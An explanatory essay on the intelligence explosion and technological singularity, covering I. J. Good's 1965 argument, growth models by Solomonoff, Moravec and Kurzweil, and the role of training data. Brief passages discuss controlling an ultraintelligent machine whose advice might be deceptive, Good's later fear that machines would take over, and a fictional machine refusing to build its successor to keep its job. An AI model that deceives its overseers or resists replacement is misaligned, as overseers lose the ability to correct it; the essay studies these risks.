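# The intelligence explosion and the technological singularity: the arguments, their critics, and their use as a reason to care about AI training data

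## What an intelligence explosion is, and where data comes into it

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that AI itself drives, with advances that would otherwise take years arriving within months or less. Building AI is intellectual work, so a machine that did it well could build a machine that did it even better, and so on. The mathematician I. J. Good set out this argument in 1965. For decades it interested mainly philosophers, futurists and science fiction writers. It now also interests economists and AI companies, because AI systems have taken over much of the routine labour in AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems.

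The definition above follows Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. They report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Whether that leads to an intelligence explosion is a separate question, but the subject's vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse.

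### Four claims under similar names

The terms "recursive self-improvement", "take-off" and "technological singularity" often appear beside "intelligence explosion", and writers use all three loosely. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" alone. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, complain that people regularly confuse feedback, automation and acceleration. Writers use these terms for four distinct claims, and evidence for one claim does little to support the next.

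The weakest claim is that AI can help to improve AI. Hardly anyone disputes this, and the same is true of many older technologies. For example, better computer chips run better software for designing chips.

A stronger claim is that the help compounds, with AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, and it can happen whether or not people remain involved. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), use the term only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. They wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. They thought an intermediate future was most likely, in which gains compound while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. So someone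 who says recursive self-improvement has begun may be right in the broad sense without having shown much about what comes next.

An intelligence explosion also requires this compounding to accelerate. Money at a fixed rate of interest compounds for ever, but its doubling time stays the same. For AI progress to accelerate, each advance must add more than enough research capacity to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Cunningham and colleagues find a gap in Good's argument here. Even if better machines can design better machines, progress will slow down if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute (computing power). They reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time, a much stricter meaning than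 Chan and colleagues give it. Even in the looser sense, an explosion takes more than acceleration. If the time AI took to double in quality fell from twelve months to eleven, progress would be accelerating, but too slightly to count as an explosion.

Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. "Fast" and "slow" describe how long it lasts, and writers have used them for anything from hours to decades. Sandberg also distinguishes a local take-off, in which one system or small group pulls ahead, from a global one, in which the whole economy advances together. Someone can accept that AI progress will speed up and still expect a slow take-off, because the acceleration may be gradual.

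The last claim is that we cannot foresee the result. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded", and thought that greater-than-human intelligence would bring it about. This claim and the one about acceleration could each be true without the other. Sandberg describes a case in which machines improve at a steady pace. They attract little notice while they are far below human level, then cross the narrow range of human ability and surpass it, and the world becomes as strange as if there had been an explosion. Conversely, progress inside AI laboratories could become very fast while much of life stayed recognisable. As Favaro and Clark remark, more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or make an election happen earlier than the date set by a constitution.

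### Three patterns of growth

The table shows the difference between compounding and accelerating growth. It assumes that some measure of AI quality starts at 1 and takes 4.5 months to double for the first time, and it gives the time needed to reach higher levels under three patterns. In linear growth the measure gains the same amount every month, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. In accelerating growth, shown in the last column, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.

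| Level reached | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 4 | 13.5 months | 9 months | 7.9 months |
| 8 | 31.5 months | 13.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 32 | 11.6 years | 22.5 months | 14.0 months |
| 512 | 192 years | 40.5 months | 17.2 months |

Both starting figures come from a worked example by Chan and colleagues. The 4.5 months is an estimate of how long better software alone now takes to halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. The 76 per cent is their calculation for a world in which AI does all AI research, using averages of rather uncertain historical estimates. By the bottom row of that column, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

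In the second row, exponential and faster-than-exponential growth differ by only about a month. Noisy measurements would make it hard to tell them apart in the early stages, which is one reason the dispute has lasted.

If the doublings in the last column continued forever, they would all fit within 19 months. This is singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date in the mathematical model. Almost nobody expects it to happen. Sandberg thinks the word "singularity" has done harm by leading people to assume that the whole subject depends on a physical impossibility, and so to dismiss it. Chan and colleagues accept that their model breaks down at the extreme, because some problems can't be solved until others are and hardware can run only so fast. Every such curve must eventually flatten. People disagree about whether AI progress would follow the steep part at all, and how far up it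 would get before flattening.

For simplicity, the worked example also assumes no shortage of compute or data. Knowing what goes into a model helps in judging how much the assumption about data matters.

### How developers make a model, and where they choose the data

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Developers show it examples rather than writing its rules by hand, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides this work into stages that run from gathering data to updating the finished product. Most large companies disclose little about how they carry out these stages. A useful exception is Olmo 3, a family of language models from the non-profit Allen Institute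 for AI, whose makers published the data and code for every step (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The models are smaller than the leading commercial ones, but commercial developers face the same decisions at each step, though they may choose differently.

The Olmo team began by collecting text, most of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which supplied 252.6 billion documents dating from before 2025. The team also used its own program to gather academic papers. The program identified itself to the sites it visited, followed site owners' rules about where such programs may go, and did not try to get past paywalls.

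The team then threw away most of the web text. Filters removed spam, adult sites, documents that were too short or repetitive, and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact and near copies reduced that to 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original number. The team also checked the academic documents for personal information. It decided to keep types of document that were meant for the public, so a conference paper that names its author's employer could stay, but a bank statement with the same details could not. Google's Gemma 3, an existing AI model, sorted the documents, so AI was already helping to decide what a new AI would learn from, though people had written the rule.

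After such filtering, a developer still has to decide how often to show the model each kind of text. The Olmo team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and graded each page for quality with a small program. The program was trained on collections of instructions, explanations and chatbot conversations, so it gave high scores to pages that resembled them. The team then trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured which did best on a set of tests, and used the results to predict the best mixture. Different tests would have produced a different mixture. The one the team chose heavily favoured science, mathematics and software. Web pages supplied 76 per cent of the final text, while Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together supplied 0.04 per cent. The average piece of computer code would appear about three times during training.

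Once the mixture is ready, pretraining teaches the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Olmo 3 was pretrained on nearly six trillion tokens. At the largest companies, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet very useful as an assistant. After pretraining, the Olmo team trained its model on another 100 billion tokens, concentrating on code, mathematics and questions with answers.

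Further training, or post-training, turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first train the model on worked examples of good responses, which people can write but another model often does. Data that AI models produce in place of people is called synthetic data, and training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have obtained highly capable models by distilling as few as 1,000 examples. Developers may then train the model on judgements of which of two answers is better, so somebody must decide whose judgements count. Finally, they set it tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical problems or programs that must pass a test. The model makes many attempts, software marks them, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Here the model's own attempts serve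 as its data, and people choose the tasks and how to mark the attempts.

Developers keep making choices about data after release, when they collect users' feedback and train on some of it. Throughout, they also decide what to write down and what to publish. The report's experts describe disclosure of training data as limited and inconsistent, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. Ettinger and colleagues point out that if outsiders cannot check whether a model's training text included the questions on a test, they cannot tell whether a new training method has improved the model's reasoning or has only brought out answers it had already seen.

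Data practices are the ways developers collect, license, filter, generate, label, record and disclose the material their models learn from. Laws now govern some of these practices.

### From the loop to the data

Data practices bear on an intelligence explosion because better data is one of the ways AI improves. In a 2026 issue of its Gradient Updates newsletter, the research organisation Epoch AI defines software progress as reaching the same ability with less training compute, through better algorithms or better data. People usually call this "algorithmic progress", but Epoch AI argues that the phrase may be a misnomer, since most of the gains might come from data. It has some evidence for this conjecture but admits that the numbers do not fully add up. If the conjecture is even partly right, an AI system that speeds up AI research will spend much of its effort filtering text, writing examples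 and devising tasks for its successors. Chan and colleagues likewise count better synthetic data among the advances that could contribute to a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from software progress alone, with no growth in hardware. They also list data as a possible constraint, since the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present pace of progress beyond 2028.

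Data could therefore speed up the loop, slow it down, or do both in different fields. It could also pass on faults. Favaro and Clark worry that the occasional misbehaviour of present models could compound as models build their successors, and training data that one model makes for the next is an obvious way this could happen.

This raises two questions. Do the arguments for an intelligence explosion hold? If they hold only in part, do they give anyone a reason to treat training data differently now, beyond the reasons that copyright, privacy and bias already supply? There is a large literature on the first question, from Good's essay to the economic models of 2026, and another on training data and its present harms. Very few authors argue explicitly from an intelligence explosion to conclusions about training data, so anyone testing that argument has to assemble much of it from work written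 for other purposes.

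## I. J. Good's argument of 1965

I. J. Good was a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing to break German codes during the Second World War. He set out his argument for an intelligence explosion three times between 1959 and 1965, and in his references he traced the idea to a book review he wrote in 1951. People nearly always quote the 1965 version. The earlier two are less polished, but in them Good gave reasons for some steps that he merely asserted in 1965.

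### The versions of 1959 and 1962

Good first made the argument at the end of a lecture at IBM, printed as Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Most of the lecture is about perceptrons, simple artificial neural networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to recognise shapes. In the last two paragraphs, Good supposes that somebody designs a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and then uses it to design a better one. He writes that an "explosion" would then "clearly" occur. People would hand every problem of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. Good thought that whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

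Good also expected a fast take-off. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to some critical size, so the transition from having no very good machines to having a great many would be very short. He valued work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this transition and let people adapt.

Good gave the second version of his argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms. Good concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, but one with the infant Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate this machine, teach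 it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An explosive development in science would follow. In a note, Good explains that by "explosive" he meant far faster than science had ever moved before, not infinitely fast.

The machines in the 1962 essay are oracles, which answer questions and give advice. They would need to give good political and economic advice, because they would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing efficient robots. Good wanted a single oracle controlled by the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he presumed the two machines would decide to join together.

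### The argument in steps

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument itself takes one more sentence. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would be far better at it than any person.
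3. It could therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine could design a better one still, and so on.
5. Therefore there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good does not state the fourth step in the famous passage, but the paper's introduction has ultraintelligent machines designing all the later ones.

The first step depends on what an ultraintelligent machine would cost. The educator B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good replied that such a machine would indeed be uneconomical, but that for double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. Good measured neither this figure nor the small percentage in the 1962 essay, and both are plausible only if human ability covers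 a narrow range, so that a builder who reached the bottom of it would soon pass the top. The lizard argument gives only weak support, because the time evolution took is a poor guide to what an engineer would have to spend. Good himself had called evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" in 1959.

Good also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. He wrote in 1962 that people might then have to settle for machines that were fantastically useful for finding information, and that translated languages and wrote music and poetry very fast but without much inspiration. He thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling.

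The second step is harder to dispute, though it compares the machine with one person, and large teams design most complicated machines. Good partly answered this objection in 1962 by arguing that machines could communicate much faster than the members of a committee can talk, and so could act as a single machine. Designs also have to be tested. A cleverer designer would need fewer experiments but would still have to wait for their results. In the 1965 paper, Good expected the designers of the first machine to proceed by trial and error, and warned that without better theory the amount of experimentation might be prohibitive.

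The third step follows if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine alone. It would be the best design people could manage, and a much better designer could improve on it, provided any improvement was possible. But Good expected that, until that machine was built, the best intellectual work would come from people and machines in close partnership. If such a partnership designed it, the machine would have to be a better designer than the partnership, which is more than the definition requires. Good also mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He did not think this was a great obstacle, since a selfish machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

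The same reasoning applies to the fourth step only if each new machine is better at designing machines. A successor that was better only at medicine or chess would not keep the process going.

### Why better machines need not mean an explosion

Even if the first four steps are all true, the conclusion does not follow, because an endless series of improvements can add up to very little.

For example, suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 in some arbitrary unit, and the ability each machine adds to its successor equals its own ability divided by the difficulty of the next improvement, which starts at 10. The first machine then adds 10, so its successor has an ability of 110. Later gains depend on how the difficulty changes, and the table shows three possibilities.

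| Designs completed | Difficulty doubles each time | Difficulty rises in proportion to ability | Difficulty stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115.5 | 120 | 121 |
| 3 | 118.4 | 130 | 133.1 |
| 10 | 121.3 | 200 | 259.4 |
| 50 | 121.4 | 600 | 11,739 |

In the first of these cases, each machine designs a better one and is a better designer than the last, but none ever reaches 122. The second machine is 10 per cent more able than the first but faces a problem twice as hard, so it adds only 5.5. If the later machines also worked faster, they would only approach the same limit sooner. In the last case, each machine adds 10 per cent, and faster work would make this steady growth accelerate.

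Good's argument therefore works only if each improvement leaves the next one no harder, or if the machines' ability grows faster than the difficulty does. Cunningham and colleagues found this premise missing. The philosopher David Chalmers had earlier included a similar premise in a stricter version of the argument, and economists have measured how quickly research gets harder.

Some of Good's remarks are relevant to the missing premise, though he did not make them for that purpose. He thought money and complexity could substitute for ingenuity, so that a well-designed machine of a billion components might be as good as a careless one of ten trillion. If so, better design alone could achieve as much as a 10,000-fold increase in components, which leaves a great deal of room for improvement. But the numbers were only an illustration, and even that much room is finite.

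In a note to the 1962 essay, however, Good wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as some businesses and countries are too large to run well. He preferred other explanations for the limits of human intelligence, such as the size of head a body can carry. An editor of the book added that some problems might hold up even a very good machine for a long time, and gave psychical research as the example.

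Part of Good's conclusion holds without the extra premise. An ultraintelligent machine by definition far surpasses every person, so the first one would already leave human intelligence far behind, even if it never designed another. The problem of controlling such a machine therefore arises with the first one, and an explosion would affect how much time there is to solve it and how large the gap becomes.

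### Control and survival

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An intelligence explosion could happen even if the machine were not docile, but people could safely leave further inventing to it only if they could control it.

Good's wording implies that people would not know how to control the machine and would have to ask it. This is circular, because they would have to trust its advice before they had the means to make it trustworthy. Mistaken or deceptive advice might look sound to anyone less intelligent than the machine. Good does not explain how to make a machine docile. In 1959 he had made designers responsible for giving machines the aim of serving people, but he did not explain how to do that either. Good (1970) proposed an association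 to deal with the dangers in *Some future social repercussions of computers*.

The paper's opening sentence is much more hopeful: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good gives little argument for this. He says the machines might solve the social problems they create as well as those "created by microbes and men", and would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He cites an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and values an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He adds that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might instead become redundant.

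People who quote Good usually leave out both the opening sentence and the condition about docility, as the film-maker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Barrat connects the hope of survival with the Cold War and with Good's experience of code-breaking machines that had helped win the Second World War. He also found a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998, in the third person, for a computing award. In it Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop machines taking over. Good still believed in the explosion, but no longer believed that people would be able to meet the condition about docility.

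### What most of the paper is about

The argument for an intelligence explosion takes up a few lines of a paper more than 50 pages long. Most of the rest is about how a machine could remember things and understand what they mean. Good thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably be a very large artificial neural network, and that its designers would need to know more about how brains do this.

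Good was more impressed by people's ability to recall things than by the amount they store. He compared recall to searching a library with index terms. Each clue makes some memories more probable and others less, and the mind retrieves the memory that best fits all the clues. If the clues are independent, the calculation simply adds the logarithm of a memory's initial probability to the information that each clue provides about it. Real clues overlap, however, so the sum needs corrections for pairs of clues, groups of three, and so on. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has 450 million pairs, too many for an ordinary computer of the time to handle conveniently.

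Good's subassembly theory was a guess at how the brain recalls information. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a word or idea corresponds to a cell assembly, a large set of neurons that fires as a unit for about half a second. Good added that when an assembly tires and breaks up, smaller and more tightly connected groups within it, called subassemblies, stay active, typically for about ten seconds. Each subassembly can belong to many assemblies, so those still active from recent thoughts jointly make the brain more likely to activate whichever assembly shares most with them. This is how a few clues can bring back a name without a step-by-step search.

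The theory also gives meaning a physical form. A statement's meaning to a listener is roughly the set of subassemblies it leaves behind, and two statements mean nearly the same thing if they leave similar sets. Good argued that storing meanings instead of wordings saves an enormous amount of storage. If there are a hundred ways to word every proposition, a brain that stored wordings would need 10,000 links to connect two propositions, one for each pair of wordings, while a brain that stored meanings would need only one link.

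A machine that only counted how often words occur together would run short of data, because no practicable sample of language would cover every pair. People can tell that "ferry" goes with "fare" even if they have never seen the two words together, because a ferry resembles a bus. Good wanted the machine to find such groups of related words on its own. He expected a human instructor to teach it much like a child, with rewards and punishments, and he estimated that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. Even at twenty words each, that is 200 million words. Good foresaw a network that would learn language from experience, but he did not foresee training on the scale of Olmo 3, which learned from more than ten thousand times as much text.

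### The forecast

In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. He then estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study of old predictions. In the conclusions of the 1965 paper, Good said only that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and he gave no total cost. Earlier in the paper he estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain would cost $100 billion, or ten dollars per neuron, and doubted that anyone would raise more than about £100 million without seeing the machine first. Muehlhauser reports that by 1970 Good had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

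All of these dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Good was more optimistic than most specialists of the time. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists that Muehlhauser describes, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 per cent thought they would take more than 50. The cost estimates remain untested because nobody has built the machine they were for.

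Good predicted the kind of machine more accurately than the date. As he expected, today's leading systems are large neural networks that handle language well and learn partly from rewards, though they don't use the miniature radio transmitters he suggested for connecting the neurons. He seems to have been wrong that machines would be of little use until they were close to setting off an explosion, since AI systems already write most of their developers' code while people still direct the research.

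## The singularity writers: Solomonoff, Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who studied how machines could learn from evidence, used a pair of equations to work out how fast an intelligence explosion would go, which Good had not done. Over the next twenty years Vernor Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made "singularity" the usual word for the subject, though they meant different things by it. Vinge meant the arrival of minds whose actions people cannot foresee. Moravec studied equations that reach infinity at a finite date, as Solomonoff had done without using the word "singularity". Kurzweil means a period of extremely fast but finite growth, in which people merge with their machines.

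### Researchers who run on the computers they improve

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) sets out a series of milestones ending with a machine many times more capable than all computer scientists together. Earlier milestones include a general theory of problem solving, a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and one that could read almost any English text and store what it learned. Solomonoff expected the reading machine to improve very rapidly, because electronic databases already held so much text. He thought the first machine with human ability in science would be expensive to train, but engineers could copy its memory cheaply. Within about ten years they could run 10,000 copies, enough to match the world's computer scientists.

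Human researchers halved the cost of computing about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that doubling the research community would shorten the halving time to two years. Cheaper computing would then make more artificial researchers affordable, and they would cut the cost faster still.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) credits Solomonoff with a simpler version of this argument. Suppose AIs do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then run on the faster computers, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year.

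| Doubling | Speed of the researchers | Time taken | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1× | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2× | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 4× | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 8× | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 5th | 16× | 6.5 weeks | 3.875 years |
| 10th | 512× | 1.4 days | 3.996 years |

After each doubling, the time left until the end of the fourth year equals the time that doubling took, and the next doubling uses only half of the time left. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, therefore approaches four years but never passes it, and the computers exceed any given speed before the four years are up.

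This series does not appear in Solomonoff's paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a leading writer on the dangers of AI, posted a version of it to a mailing list in 1996. The economist Robin Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, replied that computer power is not the same as being smart.

The answer is four years only under strong assumptions. AI must do all the research, and researchers who run twice as fast must get twice as much done. Every doubling must need the same amount of research as the last, and speed must have no physical limit. Every other step in the cycle must also speed up as much as the researchers do. The twentieth doubling would take two minutes, during which the researchers would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers.

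If each doubling needed one and a half times as much research as the one before, the total would be eight years. If it needed twice as much, every doubling would take two years, with no acceleration. Adding a fixed month to each cycle for manufacturing would also prevent computer speed from becoming infinite in a finite time, though it would still end up doubling about once a month. Ord proves a more general form of this result.

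Solomonoff's own model includes people and budgets. It has two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, and x is the amount of computing a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The first equation adds machines at a rate that depends on yearly spending, R. The second makes the growth rate of x proportional to c. The constant of proportionality, A, is set at about 0.17 so that the original community would double x every four years. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting prices buys machines equal to the original community. Solomonoff calculated that c would then become infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of the money it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51 years.

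Solomonoff based his forecast on the middle case. In 1985, he guessed, hardware with the computing power of a brain cost $10 million, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. By 2025 all 10,000 would cost $100 million. If people then spent $10 million a year, they would reach the "infinity point" in about 2036. He admitted that "infinity is a bit high" and forecast growth of at least a hundredfold instead. He thought the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling, which until then had required radically new technologies such as the transistor. He also hoped such machines would predict the results of social policies, but warned that people could feed them selected data to get the answers they wanted.

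### A limit on prediction

The researchers in the four-year series think faster but no better. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was the important kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. He thought people trying to guess at the world after the singularity should consider "strong superhumanity", which would differ from human thought in more than speed. Science fiction writers were the first to notice how hard it was to imagine that world. They could once place the unknowable millions of years in the future, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it soon.

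Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that progress would accelerate. Natural selection tests an adaptation by letting animals live or die, whereas people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would surpass people by as much as people surpass other animals, and would create still more intelligent successors on "a still-shorter time scale". This process is recursive self-improvement. Vinge didn't estimate how fast it would go and, like Good, didn't explain why each step would not be much harder than the last.

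Vinge thought the process could start with superhuman intelligence in computers, in large networks together with their users, in people with very close links to computers, or in people whose brains biologists had improved. He thought amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than building AI from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He had hoped it would also be clearly safer, but concluded that it might not be, because people have evolved to see competition as deadly.

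In the abstract of his essay, Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, which meant by 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge also gave calendar dates. He would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. If he was wrong, he expected hardware performance to begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate its increasingly complex design. He was less definite about the speed of the transition. In his notes *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he distinguished a "soft" take-off, which lasts years, from a "hard" one, and listed books by Kurzweil and Moravec under "soft".

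### How much faster each generation must be

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) supplied the mathematics that Vinge had left out. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If computers also do the research, their speed then becomes infinite at a finite date. He called the assumption "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger body of knowledge takes more computing.

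He therefore tried weaker assumptions. If speed rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is only exponential. But he was surprised to find that there is a singularity if total computing power rises with the square of knowledge. That assumption is plausible, since the power of each computer and the number of computers might both grow in proportion to knowledge.

The same result applies to generations of machines. Suppose each generation takes the same amount of research to design, the previous generation does that research, and the first design takes two years.

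| Speed of the nth designer compared with the first | Time for 10 designs | Time for 1,000 designs | Time for endlessly many |
|---|---|---|---|
| n (1, 2, 3, 4 …) | 5.9 years | 15.0 years | no limit |
| n² (1, 4, 9, 16 …) | 3.1 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| doubling (1, 2, 4, 8 …) | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4 years |

The squares give a shorter total than the doublings because they are larger at the start, and doubling overtakes them only at the seventh designer. In the first row, the designs come faster and faster, but the times never add up to a finite total. Only slightly faster growth than this is needed for a finite total. According to Ord, the nth generation must be faster than the first by more than n × log n × log log n, and so on.

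Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) shows that if technology improves at a rate proportional to some power of its present level, any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, though it may be far away. For a technology that starts by doubling every two years, the singularity is 2.9 years away with an exponent of 2, 29 years away with 1.1, and nearly 290 years away with 1.01. Moravec gave no calendar date in either note.

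He also found that if the rate of improvement is x × (1 + log x), where x is the present level, growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. Kurzweil built his theory on growth of this kind.

### Fast growth that stays finite

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology, like biological evolution, uses the results of each stage to produce the next, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. A new method takes over as the old one nears its limit, so the overall trend continues. His main evidence was the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. This speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The growth rate was itself growing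 exponentially, which is called double exponential growth.

In Kurzweil's first model, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and the rate at which knowledge grows is proportional to computing power. This produces ordinary exponential growth, which becomes doubly exponential when Kurzweil adds exponentially growing spending on computers. He explains the spending as a response to better computers, but in his equations it grows independently of them, so the model does not show self-sustaining acceleration.

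*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's best-known book, gives a second model that needs no outside money. Kurzweil assumes that knowledge becomes more valuable as it accumulates, much as a network does when it gains users, and arrives at the same equation as Moravec's x × (1 + log x). He knew that steeper growth would produce a mathematical singularity, but rejected it because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the data fitted a double exponential. He offered no measurement to show that knowledge behaves like a network.

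Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, wrote that growth rates would remain finite but become so extreme that they seemed to tear the fabric of history. Machines able to do engineering would have access to their own source code and could redesign themselves, and people would keep up by merging with them. In a Q&A about the book, Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045, when the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts, finds it unclear why the disruption would require that much intelligence, since on his forecast machines would already far exceed people in the early 2030s. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity is Nearer*, kept the date and called "singularity" a metaphor for people's present inability to comprehend the change.

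The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. Kurzweil wrote that the world would make twenty years of progress, at the year-2000 rate, in the next fourteen years, and then again in seven. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which gives intervals of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These keep shrinking, but their sum grows without limit. Bess's objection therefore applies more to Kurzweil's loose wording than to his model.

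### The choice of milestones

Kurzweil claims that the same acceleration runs through the whole history of life. He plotted key events, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, by how long ago each happened and how long it was until the next. On logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies the time by ten, the points fall close to a straight line. An obvious objection is that someone could produce such a line by choosing events that fit it. Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen lists that other people had compiled, including one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and found the same trend with more scatter. The physicist Theodore Modis grouped the events into 28 clusters and obtained a similar line.

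This answers the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit himself, but all the lists may share a bias. Their compilers knew far more about recent centuries than about remote ages, so they would tend to include more events from recent times. Anyone who picked two or three events from each tenfold span of time would also get a straight line. Two of the fifteen lists are by Modis, so the lists are not all independent. His clusters also include the formation of the Milky Way and an asteroid collision, which had nothing to do with one stage of evolution using the tools of another. If the gap between events is a steady fraction of the time before the present, the gaps shrink to nothing at whatever date the chart is drawn. The computing record is better evidence because it consists of speeds and prices, though Kurzweil chose those 49 machines too.

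### How the dates stand in December 2026

| Writer | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | A general theory of problem solving by 2035, most likely by 2010 | No agreed theory, though machines solve many problems without one |
| Solomonoff | A hundredfold larger research community by about 2036 | Not yet due |
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
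| Kurzweil | The end of Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, by 2019 | Wrong: in 2024 he still placed the physical limit in the future |
| Kurzweil | Computers that read and understand documents by about 2020 | Roughly right |
| Kurzweil | A brain's worth of computing for $1,000 in about 2023 | Probably late |
| Kurzweil | Working models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s | Wrong |
| Kurzweil | Machines indistinguishable from people in conversation by the end of 2029 | Three years left |
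| Kurzweil | The singularity in 2045 | Not yet due |

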